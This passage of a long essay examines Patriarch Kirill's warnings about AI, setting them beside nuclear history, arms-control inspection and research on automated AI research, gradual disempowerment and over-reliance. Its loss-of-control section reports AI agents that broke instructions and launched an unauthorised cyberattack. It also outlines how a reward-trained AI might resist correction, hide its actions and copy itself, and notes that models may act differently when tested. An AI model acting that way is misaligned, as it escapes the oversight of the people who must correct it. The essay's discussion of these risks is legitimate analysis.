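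Kirill feared an AI that could replace the soul, yet he said in the same speech that AI would have no spiritual dimension at all. These seemingly contradictory statements fit together if "replace" means "be used in place of". People may let a machine make decisions that used to require a conscience, even though it has none.

Kirill's comparison with tyrants supports his argument less than it seems to. In Christian belief, those tyrants had souls, and God had written his law on their hearts as on everyone else's, yet they behaved badly. So the lack of a soul doesn't settle how a machine will behave, any more than it does for a lock or a traffic light. People need to know what a powerful AI will do, and they have to find that out by examining and testing it. The comparison does support a different worry. A tyrant may hesitate or repent, and his subordinates may refuse an order that sickens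 them, but nobody would be left to refuse if machines carried out the orders.

He asked the priests to explain these dangers to their parishioners and to defend each person's God-given right to remain free, "not a managed element of a new technocratic system", as Mosregtoday quoted him from TASS. He said that both personal salvation and the country's "civilisational sovereignty" were at stake, and that soulless digital systems must not shape the minds of Russian children.

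### How AI could help the Antichrist

Kirill presented his argument about the Antichrist in two parts, one in the Duma and the other at the Supreme Church Council.

1. At the end of history the Antichrist will come and gain power over the whole world.
2. He can gain it only in a society that supports him.
3. People will support him only if they can no longer tell good from evil, and so accept a villain as a great leader and teacher.
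4. They keep the ability to tell good from evil through contact with one another, in which they love, forgive and feel compassion.
5. AI is drawing people away from that contact.

If all five are true, AI is helping to prepare a society that would welcome the Antichrist. In the Duma, Kirill said only that nobody yet knew what part AI might play.

The coming of the Antichrist is a matter of faith that no evidence available today could confirm or refute. The claim that he will need support is also theological, though it has a good basis in scripture. Kirill told the deputies that the Antichrist would not appear from the sky or climb out of the underworld, and Paul writes that the lawless one will deceive people who "refused to love the truth" (2 Thessalonians 2:10). In Revelation, however, the second beast has people killed for refusing to worship. An Antichrist with enough force might need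 willing supporters only at the start.

Judged against history, the claim about why people support villains is too narrow. Some people knew that serving a murderous government was wrong but lacked the will to refuse, out of fear or for the sake of their careers. Others had decent values but supported a villain because false information led them to believe he was protecting them from an enemy who did not exist. Kirill's own speeches could help fill both gaps. In November he paired morality with will, and in the Duma he warned that deepfakes could make truth impossible to recognise, though he did not connect that warning with the Antichrist.

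The Orthodox Church's own respect for hermits is an objection to Kirill's claim about human contact. Anthony the Great spent about twenty years alone in a deserted Egyptian fort, and Seraphim of Sarov, one of Russia's best-loved saints, lived alone in a forest for years. The Church credits hermits with unusual discernment of good and evil, so a lack of conversation cannot be what destroys it. Kirill could answer that a hermit goes into solitude to fight his own selfishness, while a person who prefers a chatbot may be avoiding anyone who would challenge it. That is a good answer, but it means the danger comes from the habits that replace human company rather than from the loss of company, so a chatbot that told its users unwelcome truths might do them less harm than a flattering friend.

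Researchers could study whether AI draws people apart and whether they become less compassionate as a result. They could spend several years following people who use chatbots for company, compare them with similar people who don't, and record how much time they spend with others, how readily they help, and how they judge cases of obvious cruelty. Even a clear result would not be enough to support Kirill's argument, which is about a whole society losing its moral judgement. A modest decline among heavy users would be a reason for concern about them, but it would not be a sign of the end.

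Most of Kirill's argument still works for a reader who does not believe in the Antichrist. People who cannot tell a villain from a great leader are in danger from any ambitious politician, so anything that weakens their judgement is worth resisting. This is the most useful part of Kirill's thinking about AI, but it is awkward for him because the same test applies to every leader whom people greet as sent by God, and he once called Putin's rule a miracle of God. Many of the Orthodox theologians who reject his teaching on the war would say that his own discernment had failed, and that AI was not the cause.

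The argument also differs from his view in 2019, when he said the danger lay in the structure of the network, because whoever sat at its centre could control everyone. By 2025 he saw the danger in people themselves, who must first be willing to accept such a ruler. This agrees better with the Church's 2001 decision that no outward sign can harm a Christian who has not renounced Christ. His birthday warning about the weak spots of a mass audience shows that he had not entirely given up the older worry. In the same interview, according to Vedomosti, he said that Orthodox preaching, by contrast, treats a human being as a living person and never as an object of psychological influence.

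### What had changed by November 2026

Much of the November speech repeated points Kirill had made before. He had said since 2024 that people cannot compete with AI intellectually and that faith is the only way out, and he had spoken of apocalyptic times. He still wanted people to master the technology rather than abolish it. He also kept returning to sovereignty, although he widened its meaning from Russian control of Russian models to "the sovereignty of all humanity".

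The claim that humans could become redundant was new. In the Duma speech, Kirill warned of a human ruler whom people would welcome because AI had helped to ruin their judgement. In November he warned of the AI itself. The difference is important for his remedy, because people with sound morals can stop a ruler who needs popular support by refusing to give it, but a machine that already runs the power stations with an army of robots does not depend on anyone's support. Only his remark about people who treat AI's advice as objective truth still connects the two dangers, since both begin when people stop judging for themselves.

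In January 2025 Kirill wanted the state and society to control AI, but in November 2026 he supposed that God would entrust this task to Christians, with an additional responsibility for Russia. He had already spoken of a Russian mission in his St Petersburg lecture, but separately from his answers about AI, and in November he connected the two.

Kirill made no detailed requests in his November speech, which Vedomosti set beside his earlier appeal to the Duma. Deputies were again in the hall, but he did not ask them for a law. The occasion may explain this, since the Council debates values and does not draft bills. He may also have been content to leave the details to others, as the Church had proposed joint church and state regulation of AI-generated content only a month earlier, according to Kommersant. He described a greater danger than he had in the Duma but offered fewer means of dealing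 with it. A rule that limits what AI may contribute to a court judgment protects a defendant even when the judge is lazy or has no faith, and nothing he asked for in November would do that.

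## The comparison with nuclear energy

Kirill compares AI with nuclear energy because he thinks people have already tamed the atom. In the Duma speech of January 2025 he said that it had become a weapon and a means of deterrence but had also found a use in peaceful life. He wanted lawmakers to set up "red flags" around AI, as states had done around nuclear energy. In Russian the phrase refers to limits, rather than warning signs as in English. It comes from wolf hunting, in which hunters string a cord of red flags around part of a forest, and the wolves, afraid to cross it, run along it towards the guns. The image may fit AI better than he intended, because the cord only stops wolves that are afraid of it, and in Vladimir Vysotsky's well-known song about such a hunt one wolf jumps over.

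Kirill ranks AI above nuclear energy in both danger and power. This ranking needs some defence, because a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and no AI system has done anything comparable. The Duma speech contains the beginnings of a defence. Kirill said there that AI would be especially dangerous if someone programmed it to damage morality, human community and the other values without which people cannot remain human. In Matthew 10:28, Jesus tells his disciples not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul. By that standard, a technology that ruins people's consciences is worse than one that destroys their cities. Readers who do not believe that harm to the soul is worse than physical destruction have no reason to accept the ranking.

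### St Seraphim and the Soviet bomb

Kirill's Church has a long history with nuclear weapons. The hermit saint Seraphim of Sarov belonged to a monastery in the town where the Soviet authorities set up their first nuclear weapons design bureau after the Second World War. They destroyed its main cathedral and six other churches to make room, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Hallowed be thy bomb* (2023). The town is still closed to outsiders.

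The fullest study of what followed is *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019), by the strategy scholar Dmitry Adamsky. He found that the alliance began from below in the early 1990s, when people in the nuclear forces and weapons laboratories turned to religion after losing their Soviet ideology and much of their funding. The state began backing it in the following decade. By the time he wrote, the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each had a patron saint. Priests sprinkled holy water at launches, submarines carried portable churches, and bomber pilots attached icons to their maps. Adamsky describes the Church as "pronuclear", unlike Christian denominations that oppose the bomb.

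Kirill helped build this alliance. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of reviews introduced by Askonas, the analyst Anya Fink notes that Adamsky credits the early work of Patriarch Alexy and Kirill, then a metropolitan, with winning over the military and nuclear elites. She thinks Adamsky underplays the resistance. More than 90 leading academics objected when Moscow's main nuclear engineering university opened a theology department in 2012, but Adamsky did not explore their protest. Fink also could not tell from the book whether young scientists and soldiers attend services out of belief or because staying away would hurt their careers.

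Churchmen and weapons scientists also came to share a story in which Seraphim foretold Russia's "nuclear shield" and even made it possible. Kirill has told versions of it more than once. On 18 October 2023 he gave a Church honour to Radiy Ilkayev, a physicist at the Sarov weapons centre, and said that Soviet scientists had created their weapons under Seraphim's protection and by "the ineffable providence of God". The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Weapons ‘Saved’ Russia* (2023) reports him saying that it was hard to say whether the country would still exist without them. Euromaidan Press' *Soviet nukes are “God’s grace,” says Russian church Patriarch Kirill* reports that he returned to the subject on 1 August 2026, the saint's summer feast day, in a sermon at the nearby Diveyevo convent. He said that the bomb had stopped an enemy's plans to destroy and enslave Russia, and that through the work of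 its builders "the grace and mercy of God appeared over our country", as translated in Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill calls Russian nuclear weapons ‘God’s grace’* (2026). He warned the Council about AI less than four months later.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's commentator objected that anyone who credits the bomb with saving Russia cannot believe in an all-powerful God. But Christians have always held that God can work through unbelievers, and the Book of Isaiah calls the pagan king Cyrus the Lord's anointed. Kirill sees providence in the weapons that protect Russia, and the trouble is that this reasoning is so easy to extend. If God guided the mostly atheist scientists who built a bomb in a wrecked monastery, he may equally have guided the Americans who built theirs first. A later patriarch could also see providence in a Russian AI that won a war.

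Some people in the Church have been uneasy about blessing weapons of mass destruction, and in 2020 the Church proposed guidelines that advised priests to stop. In May 2022 the guidelines were still a draft, and an archpriest said they would "in no way" change the practice, The Moscow Times reported.

These decades are the closest thing to a test of Kirill's remedy for AI, since he wants people of faith to keep a terrible power under control. Adamsky reports that the nuclear clergy have mainly taught discipline, motivation and patriotic duty. He expects this to make officers more likely to launch when ordered and less likely to launch without orders. He thinks the Church's encouragement may also make it easier for them to overcome their moral scruples. He considers it conceivable that believing officers would refuse an order, but he found no developed Orthodox teaching on nuclear strategy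 or operations from which they could learn when to refuse.

That gap matters because a human in the chain of command is most valuable when he doubts what he is told. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning computers reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Kirill warned in February 2026 of minds without consciences, but a chaplaincy that mostly teaches obedience does little to prepare officers to act on their own consciences at such a moment.

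### Calm about missiles, alarm about machines

On 28 November 2024, Kirill told the World Russian People's Council that stirring up fear about nuclear war was of no spiritual use. Balachuk (2024) noted in *Russian Patriarch Kirill on nuclear weapons* that Putin had approved a new nuclear doctrine nine days earlier. The doctrine allowed a nuclear response even to a conventional attack if a nuclear power supported the attacker. Kirill said that "the enemy of the human race" sows anxiety to paralyse people's will, according to The New Times' *Patriarch Kirill stated that Christians are not afraid of the end* (2024). Novaya Gazeta Europe took him to be accusing Russia's enemies, but the phrase is a traditional name for the devil. In the same speech, he said that Christians await Christ and do not fear the end of the world.

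In the longer quotation that Orthodoxia News Agency published in Greek, Kirill said that escalation threatened to become a direct clash of two worlds, and he thanked God that Putin was responding with prudence and composure. He also said that waiting for Christ was no excuse for sitting idle while evil triumphed.

Two years later Kirill told the same Council that the Apocalypse seemed closer than ever. The doctrine in the two speeches is the same. In both, he said that Christians should be hopeful and active and that the end of history belongs to God. But the speeches conflict over whether it is wise to frighten people. In 2024 he said that apocalyptic scenarios do spiritual harm, and in 2026 he described one himself. This is awkward for his own argument, because he now considers will one of the two advantages people have over AI. If fear paralyses the will, frightening people about AI weakens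 that advantage.

A cynical explanation is that he adjusts his tone to suit the state. In November 2024 the Kremlin wanted Western governments to take its nuclear threats seriously, but it did not want panic at home, so a patriarch who told Russians to stay calm was helpful. Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of Putin's administration, read out the president's greeting that day. Kirill thanked him for helping to shape policies that the Church and the Council support, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил пленарное заседание XXVI Всемирного русского народного собора* (2024). Kiriyenko had earlier run Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and Fink writes that the Church and the nuclear industry grew closer after he took over in 2005. Alarm about AI is much less of a problem for the Kremlin than nuclear panic, especially when Kirill presents Russia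 as part of the solution.

But Kirill has worried about digital technology since at least 2019, and he has continued to warn about it while one of Russia's largest state-controlled banks develops AI. If he only wanted to please the state, he could have praised Russian AI and warned only about foreign AI.

The more charitable explanation is that he applies one view to two different things. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody orders a launch, so the danger lies with people, who can repent, negotiate or lose their nerve. The fear he repeated in 2026 is of an AI that makes the decision itself. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control entirely can fear it more than a bomb without contradicting himself.

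This explains why AI worries Kirill more, but not why nuclear weapons worry him so little. Human command reassures only people who trust the commanders. Kirill trusts Putin, but most Ukrainians, who live under the threat of the same missiles, do not. Kirill had also ranked AI above nuclear energy in January 2025, when his example was harmful programming by people, so machine independence cannot be the whole reason for the ranking. His fear for people's souls fits both speeches better. He may be sincere about AI, but his calm about Russian missiles was also politically convenient.

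### What inspectors can count

The limits that Kirill praised took the form of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear activities. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. A plant's operators declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors then weigh it, take samples, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its board can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.

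The system for controlling nuclear weapons has serious gaps. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 paper on how institutions could veto dangerous uses of AI, points out that the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on spies and whistleblowers, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It also notes that powerful states can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

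The recognised nuclear states, including Russia, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer, so its inspectors do not count the warheads that Kirill attributes to providence. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could treat rather like uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what these chips have in common with nuclear material: both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, can be counted by inspectors, and come from few suppliers. A government could therefore find out who owns enough chips to train a leading model and demand to know how the owners are using them.

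Control becomes much harder once training is over. A finished model is a file, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, whereas a stolen kilogram of plutonium is missing from the owner's inventory. Running a copy also takes far less computing power than training the original. If a developer publishes the file, as many do, nobody can recall it.

Commercial use creates another difficulty for the comparison. People who buy nuclear electricity never handle the uranium, so a state can guard a few hundred sites without monitoring the customers. AI companies sell the technology itself, or access to it, to schools, banks, armies and anyone with a phone. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reports that critics of the comparison stress AI's breadth of use, the large role of private developers,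 the difficulty of detecting digital technology and the lack of agreement about its risks.

The nuclear system offers no protection against the danger Kirill described in November. An AI might behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem inspectors do not face with uranium. Deterrence is also hard to apply to AI. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which rival states would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. The threat of sabotage might restrain governments, which have something to lose, but it would not restrain a machine that had already escaped their control.

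Hatz argues that nuclear history can still teach something even where the technologies differ, partly through its failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

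If that is right, fear and self-interest did much to bring nuclear energy under control, and one of the governments that negotiated the treaty was officially atheist. This is hard to reconcile with Kirill's claim that only faith in God gives people a chance of controlling AI, and with his low opinion of nuclear alarm. He could answer that controlling AI takes more character than controlling nuclear energy did, because AI offers people advice and company. That is a fair point, but it does not remove the political problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Moscow would not trust a rival with special authority over nuclear energy, and other governments will be just as wary of Russia having a special responsibility for AI.

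## Whether AI could make people unnecessary: the research

Anyone can check some of what Kirill said in November, whatever their religion. He said that AI's own developers are alarmed and that some people take its advice as objective truth. He also relayed the fear that an AI might find humanity redundant, a possibility researchers were already studying under other names.

### What AI's developers are afraid of

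On 28 July 2026 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from those companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

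The signatories were worried because AI now does part of the work of building AI. They warned that progress might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

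They thought no company could do this alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. A company that slows down while its rivals keep going loses customers and staff to them, and one that keeps going while its rivals slow down takes the lead. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. The companies can escape this only through an agreement that binds them all and includes some way to catch cheats.

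In September Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two reasons were AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in which AI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a law to make companies assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work on their premises. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", a loop in which each AI builds a more capable one. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next. He still rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build the technology first,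 and because he expects great benefits from it and believes people can build it safely.

That last belief has drawn the sharpest criticism. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe AI is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Others distrust the warnings altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a theory that AI companies want a slowdown to escape the enormous cost of their race. Amodei has an interest in looking careful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote. But self-interest does not easily explain the letter, because many of its signers are paid partly in shares, which could lose value if progress slowed.

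The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, is a useful check on the companies because most of the more than 100 experts who contributed to it don't work for them. According to the report, current systems could not yet escape human control but were getting better at some of the abilities they would need, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is. The report makes no policy recommendations because governments commissioned it to summarize the evidence.

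Some specialists had become less worried by then. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December because he thought current methods would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn each time, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. In January David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both men reached these views before the incidents of the following summer.

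Kirill was right that experts are alarmed, provided he did not mean all of them. The alarmed developers disagree with him about the remedy. Amodei, who runs a large tech company, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants inspectors and laws, whereas the Council's delegates called each person's own restraint the decisive step.

### An AI that people cannot stop

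In the story Kirill repeated, an AI with an army of robots decides that people are a redundant link. Researchers call this kind of danger loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Developers train a model by rewarding good results, and it may learn to get the reward in ways they never intended. Any attempt to correct it would then get in the way of the reward. Owners can switch off a weak system with this fault, but they might be unable to switch off one that could hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers and run the power supply.

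In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke their instructions and acted against outside computer systems. These incidents are evidence that AI agents can disobey instructions, but not that people lose control of them, because the companies could still shut the agents down.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" in high-stakes settings, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, then reviewed the company's reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on the company's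 safeguards and training. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

This offers little reassurance, because developers are working to improve their models, and a model that is safe only because it is weak stops being safe when it improves.

Security specialists tend to see the incidents of 2026 as carelessness, while other researchers are alarmed by them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position in between. It argues that known precautions would have prevented the most prominent incident, but that more capable agents will need methods nobody has developed yet. Its outlook is cautiously optimistic: control can keep up if companies invest in it and are liable for what their agents do.

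The Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", but accepts that software can do terrible harm without being autonomous.

### How institutions could stop needing people

People could also become redundant even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described how this could happen in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to avoid constant unrest. If AI ends that dependence, governments and companies lose one of their main reasons for treating people well.

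The process begins with ordinary competition. Once an AI does a job more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps the person has higher costs than its rivals, so even a kind employer comes under pressure to switch. Wages then make up a smaller part of the economy, and the owners of AI receive a larger part. Governments get more of their revenue from those owners and give them more attention. Governments can also use AI for administration and policing, which used to require the cooperation of many thousands of people, any of whom might refuse. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, so people have less influence over the culture that forms their opinions. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, rich companies can lobby against laws that would protect workers, and a public that gets its news from those companies' products may not object.

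This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI doubles what the country produces but takes over most of the work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 360 |
| Total tax revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

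The government has over 60% more money than before, yet it depends far less on its workers. Before AI, a general strike would have halted production and left the treasury with almost nothing. Now a strike would stop only the work people still do. If that work is worth the 200 they earn, the government would lose 60 of its 420 and could wait for the strikers to give up.

Now suppose that the government spends 130 on schools and hospitals. Before AI, even a government that cared only about money would have been foolish to close them, because it would lose more than the 130 it saved if output fell by more than half without healthy and educated workers. After AI, it could close them, lose every worker in the country and still be 70 better off. This calculation could influence budgets even if nobody in the finance ministry wished people harm.

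Kirill's phrase about a redundant link in a production chain fits this process fairly well. In his version a machine judges people redundant, but here a company board or a ministry could gradually reach the same conclusion over successive budgets.

The example also shows that the country can easily afford to look after everyone. Workers' take-home pay has fallen by 280, from 420 to 140. If the government raised the tax on profits from 20% to about 36%, it could replace all of that lost pay, and the owners would still keep more than three times what they had before AI. The difficulty is political, because workers would have to win this tax after losing most of the power that strikes used to give them.

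The argument is strongest for authoritarian governments, which have less reason to care about people whose labour they no longer need, because those people's votes do not count. Governments already support many people who produce nothing for them, and democracies treat pensioners generously. But pensioners vote, and they have children who work and vote.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can also fund themselves without relying on their people's work. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to keep their subjects comfortable without giving them much say in government. Norway stayed a democracy after oil made it rich, but it was already one when it found the oil in 1969. That suggests people should secure their rights and their share of the profits while employers and governments still need them. Anthropic has proposed measures of this kind, including capital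 accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job, so it helps only while there are jobs to take. A capital account that pays its holder a share of profits would still have value if there were no jobs.

### Whether AI is replacing people yet

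AI research is a good place to look for evidence, because the people who do it have the best models and know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

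The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but in only 25% of attempts to write the software that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers have learned to give the agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

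One small survey in the same material produced a result uncomfortably close to what Kirill fears. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its newest internal model and the help of a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. All but one chose the new model.

But the researchers still supplied most of the ideas. Those who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. Some who worked on its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer. Others complained that the agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking. OpenAI was also still hiring. TechRadar's *OpenAI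 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that contributions to safety work by the company's researchers rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of recruitment.

METR found a larger effect at Anthropic after its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably the main reason. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, one of the report's most alarmed readers, thinks a simple projection puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year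 away.

There are good reasons to be more cautious. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks that a program can grade, and the gain may be smaller on messier work. Anthropic also blacked out much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, pointed out that METR did not think AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

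The same day, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

AI can do much of the work while people remain essential. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project takes half as long. A faster AI could not shorten the project further unless it took over some of the people's work. Their work is then more valuable than before because it alone determines how long the project takes, so their employer also has more to gain by replacing them.

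The evidence from outside the AI companies is older and more mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses the payroll records of millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, they linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%.

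Both results may be right. A company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so the people it already employs see no change in their pay. An average across workers of all ages can therefore hide a loss for the youngest. But the data in both studies predate the much more capable agents of 2026, so they can't show how those agents are affecting employment.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that better AI will transform work as quickly as its developers expect. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but they expect people and organisations, which change more slowly than the models, to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR's caveat about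 well-specified tasks is consistent with this.

This is a strong argument against expecting mass redundancy next year. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is to blame for mistakes, and a better program does little to speed that up. The argument is much weaker against Kulveit and his colleagues, who describe people losing influence gradually and through institutions. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, people will still have to pass laws to protect themselves, but they will have more time to do it.

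### Whether people believe whatever AI tells them

Kirill said that some people already treat AI's advice as objective truth. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to know when the AI is wrong, so they often put errors in its answers themselves.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how faulty AI advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice in all six cases, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three. Despite their training, the doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. But the trial had no group without AI, so it does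 not show whether bad advice made the doctors worse than they would have been alone or whether they only missed out on good advice.

Patients may behave differently. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the same cases directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The people who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Some had left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the chatbot suggested a correct condition but the person did not include it in the final answer. These people did not treat the chatbot as an oracle, and some would have done better if they had accepted its suggestion. The study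 appeared in February 2026 but used models from 2024, so newer ones might ask better questions.

What people say about AI can also differ from what they do with it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without checking its accuracy. Most of these employees presumably don't think AI is infallible, but skip the check because it takes time, the answer looks plausible and somebody is waiting for the work.

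Cases closer to what Kirill described are rare. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI classifier to look for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the person's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a far-fetched theory. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 of them daily. Users also tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its models to please people could make the problem worse.

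Kirill's claim is true of "some people", as he said, but it doesn't describe the public as a whole, most of whom say they distrust AI. The more common danger is that people who know AI makes mistakes stop looking for them.

People who rely on AI may also lose the ability to find its mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop, such as a change in the kind of patient or the doctors' workload. If the AI was the cause, a clinic that wants its doctors to notice the program's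 mistakes should have them work without it regularly, even though they would miss some growths that it would have caught.

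## Russia's claimed mission and the state's AI policy

On the day Kirill said that Russia bore an additional responsibility for AI, Vladimir Putin spoke elsewhere in Moscow at AI Journey, the bank Sber's annual conference, and urged Russians to use AI more. What the Russian state does matters a great deal to Kirill's claim, because believers who can resist a machine's bad advice on their own still can't inspect a data centre or stop a ministry from putting a program in charge of a power grid.

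### Putin's speech at AI Journey

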